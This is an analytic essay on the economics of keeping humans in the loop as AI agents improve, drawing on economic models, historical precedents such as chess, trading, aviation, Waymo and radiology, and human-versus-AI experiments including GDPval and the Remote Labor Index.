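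They combined these estimates with wages, firm sizes and a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the work, covering 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. If each firm built its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for the visual part of these tasks, with 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. The other 89.2% would stay with people because the fixed cost is too high. In the model, engineering alone costs about $2.1 million up front and $295,000 a year, so more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing.

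#### What happens when firms share a system

The result reverses if many firms use the same system. When Li and colleagues let all firms in a narrowly defined industry share one, automation became worthwhile for 96.7% of visual work, measured by pay. With one system per task for the whole economy, the figure was 99.6%, including 95.8 percentage points for full automation. In that case, people kept a share of the visual work only in a few tasks with many categories or little labour to save.

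This undermines the claim that partial automation will last, at least for AI that vendors sell as a service. OpenAI and Anthropic already spread the cost of a model over millions of customers. But sharing across the whole economy is an upper bound, because it assumes one system suits every firm that does the task. A hospital and an insurer, for example, may both read scans but need different information from them.

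Li and colleagues also expect falling costs to widen the range of tasks worth automating. They assume the price of computing falls 22% a year, but don't report what would happen if it fell faster. In their model, cheaper computing would reduce training costs but not engineering costs, so it would do more to move existing users towards full automation than to bring in small firms, unless AI made the engineering cheaper too.

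Their results apply only to computer vision tasks that involve sorting images into categories. They argue that language models have similar cost curves, but they didn't estimate them. The link between uncertainty and working time is also questionable for longer jobs, because it rests on psychological experiments about quick choices and reading. A radiologist with a shortlist of diagnoses, for example, may still have to examine the whole scan.

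Partial automation does not always mean a copilot. Among the systems that partly automated a task for an industry, the average one did 93.4% of the visual work. That could mean a person confirms every case from a shortlist, or that the AI settles most cases alone and passes the rest to a person. Both arrangements could save the same amount of labour, but only the first keeps a human in the loop for every case.

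A firm would pay for expensive gains in accuracy mainly to remove the last human check. In the five-step job, raising q from 0.95 to 0.99 shortens a single final check from 3.9 minutes to 3.2, which is hardly worth paying for. But it reduces the chance that an unchecked job is wrong from 23% to 5%.

### Verification as the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect firms to remove people even where the AI hasn't proved reliable enough to justify it. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and expertise. As the gap widens, AI can do more work that nobody can afford to check.

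They divide work into four zones according to these costs.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Early products succeeded in the safe zone, with output that a person can judge in seconds, such as a picture, a chatbot's answer or a few lines of code. Longer and more consequential tasks push agents into the runaway risk zone, where they can do the work almost for free but an expert would need days to confirm that it is right.

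Catalini and colleagues expect unverified deployment of agents to become "privately rational" even when it is bad for society. In their model of the economy, an agent's work adds to useful output only to the extent that people can verify it. If agents could do 1,000 hours of work but people could verify only 30% of it, the useful contribution would be 300 hours. The other 700 would use up resources and might contain hidden mistakes. A firm may still profit from deploying all of it, because it gets the savings at once while customers or the public bear much of the eventual harm.

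They also call keeping a human in the loop unstable, for two reasons. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so automating those tasks reduces the supply of future reviewers. Experts who record their judgements also produce the training data for their replacements. If one AI is used to check another, both may miss the same errors.

The paper is theoretical, and how fast the gap will widen is an empirical question. Part of the bottleneck also comes from the paper's definitions. Catalini and colleagues count a check as human verification only while nobody can reduce it to a measurement, and as execution once a programmer writes an automatic test for it. So human verification will always look scarce in their framework, even if it shrinks to a small part of the work. Whether a bottleneck remains in practice depends on how much of the checking can be taken over by tests,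 formal proofs and better review tools.

Liability could also change the outcome. In the five-step job, a firm that bears the full four-hour loss from an error should check every step. If its customers bear 95% of that loss, the firm loses only 12 minutes per error and will save money by checking nothing. The technology is the same in both cases, so anyone forecasting autonomy also needs to predict who will pay for mistakes.

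### Why long tasks cost more than short ones

Checking also costs more on longer tasks, because the agent fails more often and someone has to review each failed attempt. The simplest model uses the agent's time horizon, H, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of the task, its chance of completing a task of length L is 0.5^(L/H). On a task twice as long as its horizon, it succeeds a quarter of the time and needs four attempts on average.

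The agent may instead become less likely to fail as it goes on, perhaps because most fatal mistakes are misunderstandings at the start. A common way to represent this is to raise L/H to a power k below 1 before using it as the exponent. Constant and declining failure rates fit the existing measurements about equally well, but the predicted success rates differ on long tasks, where there is little data.

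Suppose an agent has a horizon of 20 hours and costs $10 in computing for each hour of skilled human work it attempts. A person earns $100 an hour and takes a fifth of the task's length to check each attempt. Each attempt therefore costs $30 per hour of work, $10 for computing and $20 for checking. The table uses k = 0.7 for the declining rate.

| Length of task | Cost by hand | Agent, constant failure rate | Agent, declining failure rate |
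|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $1,000 | $424 | $460 |
| 20 hours | $2,000 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $4,800 | $3,700 |
| 80 hours | $8,000 | $38,400 | $14,900 |
| 160 hours | $16,000 | about $1.2 million | about $94,000 |

The agent is cheaper than a person for tasks of up to about 35 hours if its failure rate is constant, and 44 hours if the rate declines. Either free computing or halving the time a person needs for each check would raise these limits to about 46 and 67 hours, while doubling the horizon would raise them to about 69 and 88 hours. More reliable AI therefore helps more than cheaper AI, which reduces neither the number of attempts nor the time spent reviewing them.

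The very high costs at the bottom of the table overstate the problem, because no sensible manager would keep restarting a month of work from scratch. If the failure rate is constant, splitting the 80-hour task into four 20-hour pieces and checking each before starting the next would cut the cost from $38,400 to $4,800, well below the cost of having a person do it. This works only if the task divides cleanly and a reviewer can judge each piece separately. An agent that can save its progress and repair a faulty attempt would also do better than the one in the model.

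In the model, the best arrangement for long tasks is usually an agent that works alone for a stretch and then stops for review. These stretches should lengthen as agents become able to complete longer tasks. They can be longer still in jobs that software can check, such as code with a thorough set of tests, because each attempt takes little human labour.

### The economic prize for autonomy

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND simulation, models the whole economy rather than a single firm. It compares two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can make more copies of them as computing power grows.

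Research drives growth in the model. New ideas raise productivity but get harder to find, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. Tool World can add researchers only as fast as the human population grows, while Agent World can add copies of its AI. Sytsma ran the model many times, varying assumptions such as investment in computing and how much computing an agent needs. Agent World's annual growth rate was higher by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

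In different places, the report describes the Agent World economy in 2045 as three, 3.6 or nearly four times as large as the Tool World economy. These averages are raised by a few explosive runs in which the gap reached several orders of magnitude. A better guide to a typical run is a steady advantage of 2.6 percentage points in annual growth, which would make the Agent World economy about 1.7 times as large after 20 years.

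Sytsma's simulation measures how strong the incentive to remove people would be if Agent World were possible. Tool World does worse largely because Sytsma defines it as limited by the number of people and defines Agent World as free of that limit. Sytsma also assumes that, in Agent World, developers have solved the problems of safety and the transition costs nothing. The simulation doesn't estimate how likely either world is, and Sytsma says the scenarios aren't predictions.

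The gain in Agent World gives governments a stronger reason to permit autonomy than it gives any single firm to adopt it. A company that drops a reviewer saves that reviewer's time, but most of the growth in Agent World comes from new ideas that benefit everyone. The agents in the simulation are also far more capable than a program that can fix a bug alone. Most of the gain arrives only when AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce, so an economy could give most of its routine tasks to autonomous agents and still be much closer to Tool World.

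### Where the models disagree

Four quantities account for most of the disagreement about whether firms will keep people in the loop.

| Quantity | Assumption that favours frequent checks | Assumption that favours fewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check a longer piece of work | It grows in proportion to the work, as in the model of long tasks | It stays the same, as Demirer and colleagues assume |
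| Cost of reliability | Each firm pays for its own system, as in the firm-level results of Li and colleagues | Many firms share one system, or the AI improves at no cost to them |
| Failure during long tasks | The agent is as likely to fail late as early | The agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on |
| Cost of missed errors to the firm | The firm pays for the harm | Others pay for much of it, as Catalini and colleagues expect |

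Checking time would be the easiest quantity for researchers to measure. They could plant known errors in AI work of different lengths, then record how long reviewers take and what share of the errors they find. If a reviewer needs ten times as long to check ten steps as one, reviewing only at the end saves no time and lets early mistakes affect later steps. If the reviewer needs only twice as long and finds nearly as many of the errors, firms have a strong reason to let agents finish all ten steps before review.

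The models also disagree about what a firm does when checking becomes too expensive. In the chaining model and the model of long tasks, the firm gives the work back to a person. Catalini and colleagues expect the firm to deploy the AI unchecked. Very expensive checking could therefore lead to less autonomy or to much more, depending on how much of the harm from mistakes the firm has to pay for.

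## Chess, trading, flying, driving and radiology as precedents

People had to decide how much a machine should do on its own long before language models existed. Chess players, stock traders, airlines, taxi companies and hospitals have all faced that decision and reached different answers. Their histories show what people did as machines caught up with them, whereas the economic models can only predict it.

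### Chess

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* treats comparing the best human with an engine as pointless after 2005.

For some years, a person with a chess engine seemed stronger than an engine alone. These teams, called centaurs, competed in "freestyle" tournaments that allowed any computer help. Gwern describes how the person's role shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the engines did most of the playing, and the people, who weren't always grandmasters, chose among moves suggested by several engines. From about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

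The best data on freestyle chess are less clear-cut. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a 2013 engine to grade 850 performances from the eight main freestyle events of 2005 to 2008, and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 engine's preferred move, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the engines playing alone. The events also had different time limits, so the comparison can't show exactly when having a human on the team stopped helping.

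People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines freely. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) recalls winning a 2017 game with a move he had prepared in advance. Engines had overlooked it because it seemed to lose a piece at a shallow search depth. He writes that neural-network engines removed most such chances within about two years. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, while Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. According to an article reposted on Slashdot, 119 of the 136 games in Edwards's championship were draws.

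The many draws between centaurs (human-engine teams) suggest that people rarely add enough to win, but we can't infer from a draw whether either team would have beaten an engine alone. A commenter on *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* argues that people still help by finding mistakes in opening books and by comparing engines with different weaknesses.

People kept adding strength to chess engines for perhaps two years after 2005 in games that lasted a few hours, and for about fifteen years in games where players had days per move. If other work is similar, copilots will last longest where people have time to do their own research.

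Chess is weaker evidence about deployment. Engines now play the strongest chess, but most games are still between two people who have agreed not to use an engine, because they play for the contest itself.

### Trading

The New York Stock Exchange began routing small orders electronically in the 1970s. Over the next three decades, programs went from carrying orders to deciding what to trade. High-frequency firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, account for about half of US stock trading by common estimates. Other programs split large orders from pension funds into small ones. People still make many of the slower decisions, such as which companies a fund should own, so the share of trading that is automated depends on whether we count orders or investment decisions.

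Programs took over individual trades from people because they were faster. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, even without stopping to think. A program that reacts in 20 microseconds could make 10,000 decisions in that time. By the time someone had approved a trade, the price would have moved, so even perfect human judgement would be worth little.

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital installed new trading software on all but one of its servers. Old code on the remaining server sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because a high-frequency firm can't keep many people in its trading loops and stay profitable, and people outside those loops struggle to find a fault before the losses mount.

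After Knight's collapse, trading firms and their regulators relied on automatic safeguards, such as caps on a firm's orders and pauses when prices move too far, rather than returning to human approval. People now set the limits beforehand and investigate problems afterwards. A single bad order usually loses little money, so the safeguards mainly have to stop a program from repeating it thousands of times.

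### Flying

In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an automatic stabiliser near Paris by taking his hands off the controls in flight. By the mid-1960s, airliners could land automatically with passengers aboard. Autopilots now do most of the flying on a typical airline trip, yet US rules require at least two pilots on a large airliner, and virtually no airline passengers fly without a pilot.

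Some long-distance airliners of the 1940s carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Automation eliminated those three jobs one at a time. Airliners still have two pilots, partly in case one falls ill and partly to handle emergencies that the autopilot wasn't programmed for. In January 2009, for example, geese disabled both engines of a US Airways jet shortly after it left New York. The crew landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

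Accident records can't show whether pilots prevent more airline accidents than they cause, because the records omit the accidents that pilots prevent. Gwern doubts that pilots make flying safer on balance, since human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents. But suppose that over some period pilots cause eight crashes, machines cause two, and pilots prevent another 50. Human error would account for 80% of crashes, yet removing the pilots would raise the total from 10 to 52. Nobody knows how many crashes pilots actually prevent, and airlines have no pilotless flights to compare with.

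Airlines also have little financial reason to try removing pilots. If a pilot costs $300 an hour and the plane carries 150 passengers, removing one pilot saves $2 per passenger per hour. One or two passengers cover a taxi driver's whole wage, so taxi companies have a much stronger reason to automate.

### Driving

Driver assistance began with cruise control in the 1950s and now includes systems that steer and brake while the driver watches the road. In 2020, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. It now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

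Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. That total is less than 0.01% of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive in a single year. In nearly every other car, a person is still responsible for the driving, with or without assistance.

Waymo calculates that over those 270 million miles its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the company's software and cars keep changing, so the record from older miles may be a poor guide to today's system. He also objects to calling the cars autonomous, because remote staff can step in when one has trouble. A Waymo is still an autonomous agent by the definitions used here, since it doesn't wait for a person to approve each manoeuvre, but how often it needs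 help greatly affects cost and employment.

California restricted Waymo's driverless cars despite their good average performance. On 5 November 2026, three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo, which reported no injuries or collisions in the construction-zone incidents, then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's ban will last until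 Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problems that led to it (Kelety, 2026).

The crash figures are consistent with the ban. Passengers could not take freeway rides in California until November 2025, so city streets probably account for most of the miles in Waymo's comparison. An average over all roads can hide a weakness in one situation. Three cars making the same mistake in the same place also pose a different kind of risk from three careless drivers, because every car with that software may share the fault.

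Waymo's expansion has depended on permission for particular places and types of road, and officials can withdraw it. The company had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and gradually resumed them from late July. It is now testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, a return to human supervision. Forecasts of autonomous driving should therefore specify the type of road and allow for reversals.

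### Radiology

Computers have helped radiologists read mammograms since the 1990s. Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US regulators approved such aids in 1998 and that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for their use in 2001. By 2010, radiologists used them on about 74% of US mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the aids carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. Widespread use was a sign of the aids' profitability rather than their usefulness.

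In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% since 2016, and that employers have struggled to fill vacancies. Hinton later said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

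His forecast was partly right about AI's ability. Mousa describes models that beat radiologists on standard tests, though their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. The prediction about jobs did not account for radiologists' other work. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Demand for scans has also grown. Neither fact prevents AI from reading scans alone, so the number of radiologists is a poor measure of AI's autonomy. A more direct obstacle to autonomy is that Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurer for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read.

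#### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

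| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not. The second measure matters because a screening programme can detect more cancers by finding harmless ones. The trial ruled out AI support being more than 20% worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

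According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, only one radiologist read each of about 90% of the examinations. That implies an average of 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44.2% reduction in workload reported in the trial. The AI decided on its own whether a second radiologist was necessary, but a radiologist still read every examination. The trial therefore supports replacing one of the two human checks, but it didn't test replacing both.

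#### Reading without a radiologist

Other evidence suggests that AI could sometimes read mammograms alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, enough to meet the trial's standard for being no worse. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained EU certification for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist still reads each of the other mammograms.

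Even after an AI is certified, other rules can prevent its autonomous use. Oxipit has EU clearance for software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself, but Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that UK rules prohibit its autonomous use because a human must sign the report.

Besides the rules, the systems' accuracy limits how much they can do alone. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which systems tuned to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. Suppose 600 of a hospital's 1,000 X-rays are normal. The AI could clear between 168 and 402 of them alone while missing up to four of the 400 abnormal ones, and radiologists would still have to read more than half of the total. Even with full autonomy on the easy cases, the hospital would be using a mixture of agent and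 copilot.

Radiologists disagree about whether even the easy cases need them. AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* covered a debate in which Saurabh Jha compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine reports without a pathologist counting again. His opponent, Warren Gefter, called fully autonomous reading of all chest X-rays "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future", according to Klenske. They could both be right, because Jha was arguing for taking people out of only some readings.

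### Features that went with autonomy

Four features help explain the differences between these fields. Two of them are fast feedback, which means people soon learn whether a decision was right, and clear scoring, which means they can agree on the answer.

| Field | Fast feedback | Cheap errors | Clear scoring | No licence or permit needed | Who makes the routine decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
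| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Engines, wherever the players allow them |
| Trading | Yes | One at a time, yes | Yes | For the firm, no; for each order, yes | Programs |
| Flying | Yes | No | Mostly | No | Autopilots, with two pilots supervising |
| Driving | Yes, but crashes are rare | No | Mostly | No | People, except in driverless taxis |
| Radiology | No, a missed cancer can take two years to appear | No | Partly | No | Radiologists, often with AI |

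Chess and trading have most of the features and the most autonomy, and radiology has the fewest. But the features tend to occur together, so the table can't show which of them matters. For example, governments require licences largely because errors can do serious damage, and removing the licence requirement wouldn't make those errors less damaging.

Driverless taxis are the most informative row because they operate even though their errors can do serious harm and they need a permit. Waymo had a strong financial reason to remove the driver, and could collect evidence over millions of miles before asking for more freedom. Flying has faster feedback than radiology and a much longer record of automation, yet it has kept its pilots, perhaps because they cost so little per passenger. The cost of the human relative to the cost of the job may deserve its own column, although adding a column for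 every case that doesn't fit would risk overfitting.

### Can five cases support a base rate?

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which something happened. Here it would be the share of fields in which machines came to work alone once they were good enough. If chess and trading count as autonomous and flying and radiology as copilots, the base rate is two or three out of five, depending on how driving is classified. Even if the five fields were a random sample, two out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

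These five precedents aren't a random sample. Writers return to chess and radiology because both make good stories, one about machines overtaking people and the other about a failed prediction. Adding less famous cases could easily change which outcome looks more common. Mousa mentions that machines make 94% of content-moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Including those, along with spam filters and lifts without operators, would make autonomy look like the normal outcome, while including surgery and criminal sentencing would make copilots look more common.

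The count also depends on when we take it. In 2019, driving would have been a clear case of copilots. Planes still have pilots about 60 years after the first automatic landings with passengers, but this only shows that replacing them takes at least 60 years, if it happens at all. Three of the five fields also require approval from safety regulators who tend to reason alike, so those three aren't independent evidence.

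Each system in these precedents did one job, and engineers could spend years testing it. The same language model can answer tax questions and write software, which makes it cheaper to deploy in a new field but harder to test in advance. It's unclear which effect is larger.

The cases are more useful for ruling out general claims. Flying shows that capable machines don't always replace the people around them quickly, and trading shows that people don't always insist on approving decisions that involve large sums. The cases also suggest looking at tasks within a job, since radiology as a whole still looks like a copilot field even as AI begins to clear some normal scans on its own.

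To get a usable base rate, researchers would need to choose the tasks before looking at the outcomes. They could take every task in which a machine matched skilled people in a realistic trial before, say, 2015, and record whether a person still approved each decision five and ten years later. Until someone does that, forecasters should give very little weight to a base rate drawn from these five cases.

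## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

An experiment can measure whether keeping a person involved improves the result by giving the same tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to people using AI. Fair comparisons of this kind between people and machines are rare in the historical record.

### Three arms, three comparisons

Suppose people working alone score 70 on a set of tasks, AI working alone scores 80, and people working with the AI score 76.

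| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the human from using AI | 76 − 70 | +6 |
| Human's contribution to the AI | 76 − 80 | −4 |
| Gain over the better of the two | 76 − 80 | −4 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the first number, but an employer who looked only at that number would buy the copilot and get a score four points lower than the AI's alone. The last two quantities, people's contribution to the AI and the gain over the better of the two, are equal here only because the AI is the stronger party. If people scored 85 alone and 88 with the AI, their contribution would be +8 and the gain over the better of the two would be +3.

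Studies of copilots usually compare people who have AI with people who don't, and leave out the AI working alone. The research group METR's trial of experienced programmers and the Swedish mammography study both did this. Such studies can show that a copilot is worth buying, but not that its user is needed. That is sometimes enough, because the law requires a person anyway. But the results for AI working alone matter most for forecasting whether people will stay involved.

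### When a reviewer improves the result

Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is right. A reviewer corrects a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share f of the right ones by changing them. Reviewing therefore turns (1 − p)r of all answers from wrong to right, and pf from right to wrong, for a net change of

(1 − p)r − pf.

This is positive when p is below r/(r + f). For a reviewer who corrects half the errors and makes 2% of the right answers wrong, the threshold is 0.5/0.52, or about 0.96. The table shows how this reviewer changes 1,000 answers.

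| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 16 | +84 |
| 90% | 50 | 18 | +32 |
| 95% | 25 | 19 | +6 |
| 98% | 10 | 20 | −10 |

If each review takes three minutes, the reviewer spends 50 hours on the batch. That is 36 minutes for each error removed if the AI is 80% accurate, and more than eight hours if it is 95% accurate. Most firms would stop reviewing at an AI accuracy well below the level at which the reviewer adds more errors than they remove.

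The earlier calculation for the five-step job assumed that the checker could miss errors but would never reject good work, so f was zero. Under that assumption, a check can waste time but can't lower accuracy. Once the AI is good, even a small f matters a lot, because there are more right answers for the checker to reject. Raising f from 2% to 10% lowers the threshold from 0.96 to 0.83.

Both r and f change as models improve. The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and people pay less attention when errors are rare, so r may fall as p rises. The formula also weights all mistakes equally, although a pharmacist who introduces errors into ten correct labels but stops one fatal dose has done well.

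### Experiments from before 2024

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest meta-analysis of experiments that report results for people alone, AI alone and both together. It pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measures each difference in standard deviations so that a test of doctors can be compared with a test of online workers.

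| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

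On average, people performed better with AI than without it, but the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. The most important factor was which of the two was better. Combining them improved performance when people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one set of experiments in the review show how this happens. In both, participants saw an example and an AI's prediction, then gave their own answer. The tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

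| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Human's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 |

Since p is 0.73 in both rows, the whole difference comes from r and f. To raise the bird score to 90%, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, if they corrected 30% of its errors, they must also have changed about 17% of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This seems to fit the bird result, and it would explain why human review starts to lower accuracy at around the point where the AI becomes more accurate than the reviewers.

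It would be a mistake to read the meta-analysis as a verdict on today's copilots.

The review stops in mid-2023, so most of its experiments used narrow classifiers rather than language models. About 85% of the measurements concerned a choice between fixed options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did better. Their average gain was 0.22, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The results for creating content were also promising but imprecise. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, which many designers had hoped would help, made no significant difference.

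#### Physicians with GPT-4

A trial of physicians found the same pattern with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. Each had an hour for up to six cases. Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

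*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a median score of 76% for people using GPT-4 and 74% for people without it. The adjusted difference was two points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 working alone on the same cases had a median of 92%, 16 points higher than people using it.

GPT-4's lead over the unaided physicians is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points. The trial also didn't measure why physicians with access to GPT-4 failed to benefit from it. They may have prompted the model badly, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Training could fix bad prompting and make the copilot much more effective, whereas a habit of overruling a better diagnostician is a reason to remove the physician. The cases were also already written up,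 so the trial provides little evidence about examining a patient or deciding what to ask.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients in five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. The same model could therefore help physicians plan treatment even if it was nearly useless as a copilot for diagnosis.

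### Agents against professionals on whole jobs

Newer tests compare an entire piece of professional work done by AI with one done by a person. They include AI working alone, which copilot studies leave out, but most don't include people and AI working together.

#### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. The tasks draw on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task requires a product such as a spreadsheet or a presentation, and a professional takes about seven hours on average to complete one. An expert in the field ranks the model's work and a professional's without knowing which is which.

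At the launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or drew 47% of these comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%, CoinGeek reported. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). If there were no draws, parity with professionals would be 50%, so models went from slightly below parity to well above it in about three months.

More recent scores are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs a version called GDPval-AA that compares models with one another and gives them Elo ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ten points ahead of the third-placed model, so it would be expected to win about 51% of comparisons between the two. These ratings rank the models but don't measure how often any of them beats a professional.

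Patwardhan and colleagues also analysed expert oversight of the model and found that it could be faster and cheaper than an expert working unaided. That comparison doesn't show whether the expert's involvement makes the work better than the model's alone, and at a win rate of 71% it's no longer safe to assume that it does.

#### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance projects have proved much harder. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI assembled 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of work, worth over $140,000. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this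 standard.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November 2026, about twice as much as Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*).

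That rise overstates how fast the models improved, because their scaffolds improved too. For the round that included Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised its work until the work passed or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. The trend is still informative about deployment, because customers can also buy better scaffolds.

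The human baseline is also uncertain, because the freelancer's work sets the standard and so passes by definition. If a second freelancer did the same 240 projects, some of the work would surely fall short of that standard. Until someone runs that test, we don't know whether the human pass rate to compare with 41.3% is 90% or 60%.

An agent can be worth using even if its automation rate is low. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. Suppose a person spends one hour checking the agent's attempt and, if it fails, does the whole project by hand.

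| Best agent at the time | Automation rate | Average human time per project |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | None | 11.5 hours |
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 12.2 hours |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 10.7 hours |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 7.8 hours |

Trying the agent first saves time once it succeeds on more than about 9% of projects (one in 11.5). The best agents exceeded that rate during 2026. The person in this example still does most of the projects, but the agent works autonomously, with one check at the end, rather than as a copilot. People could remain essential to the quality of freelance work long after copilots had become rare in it.

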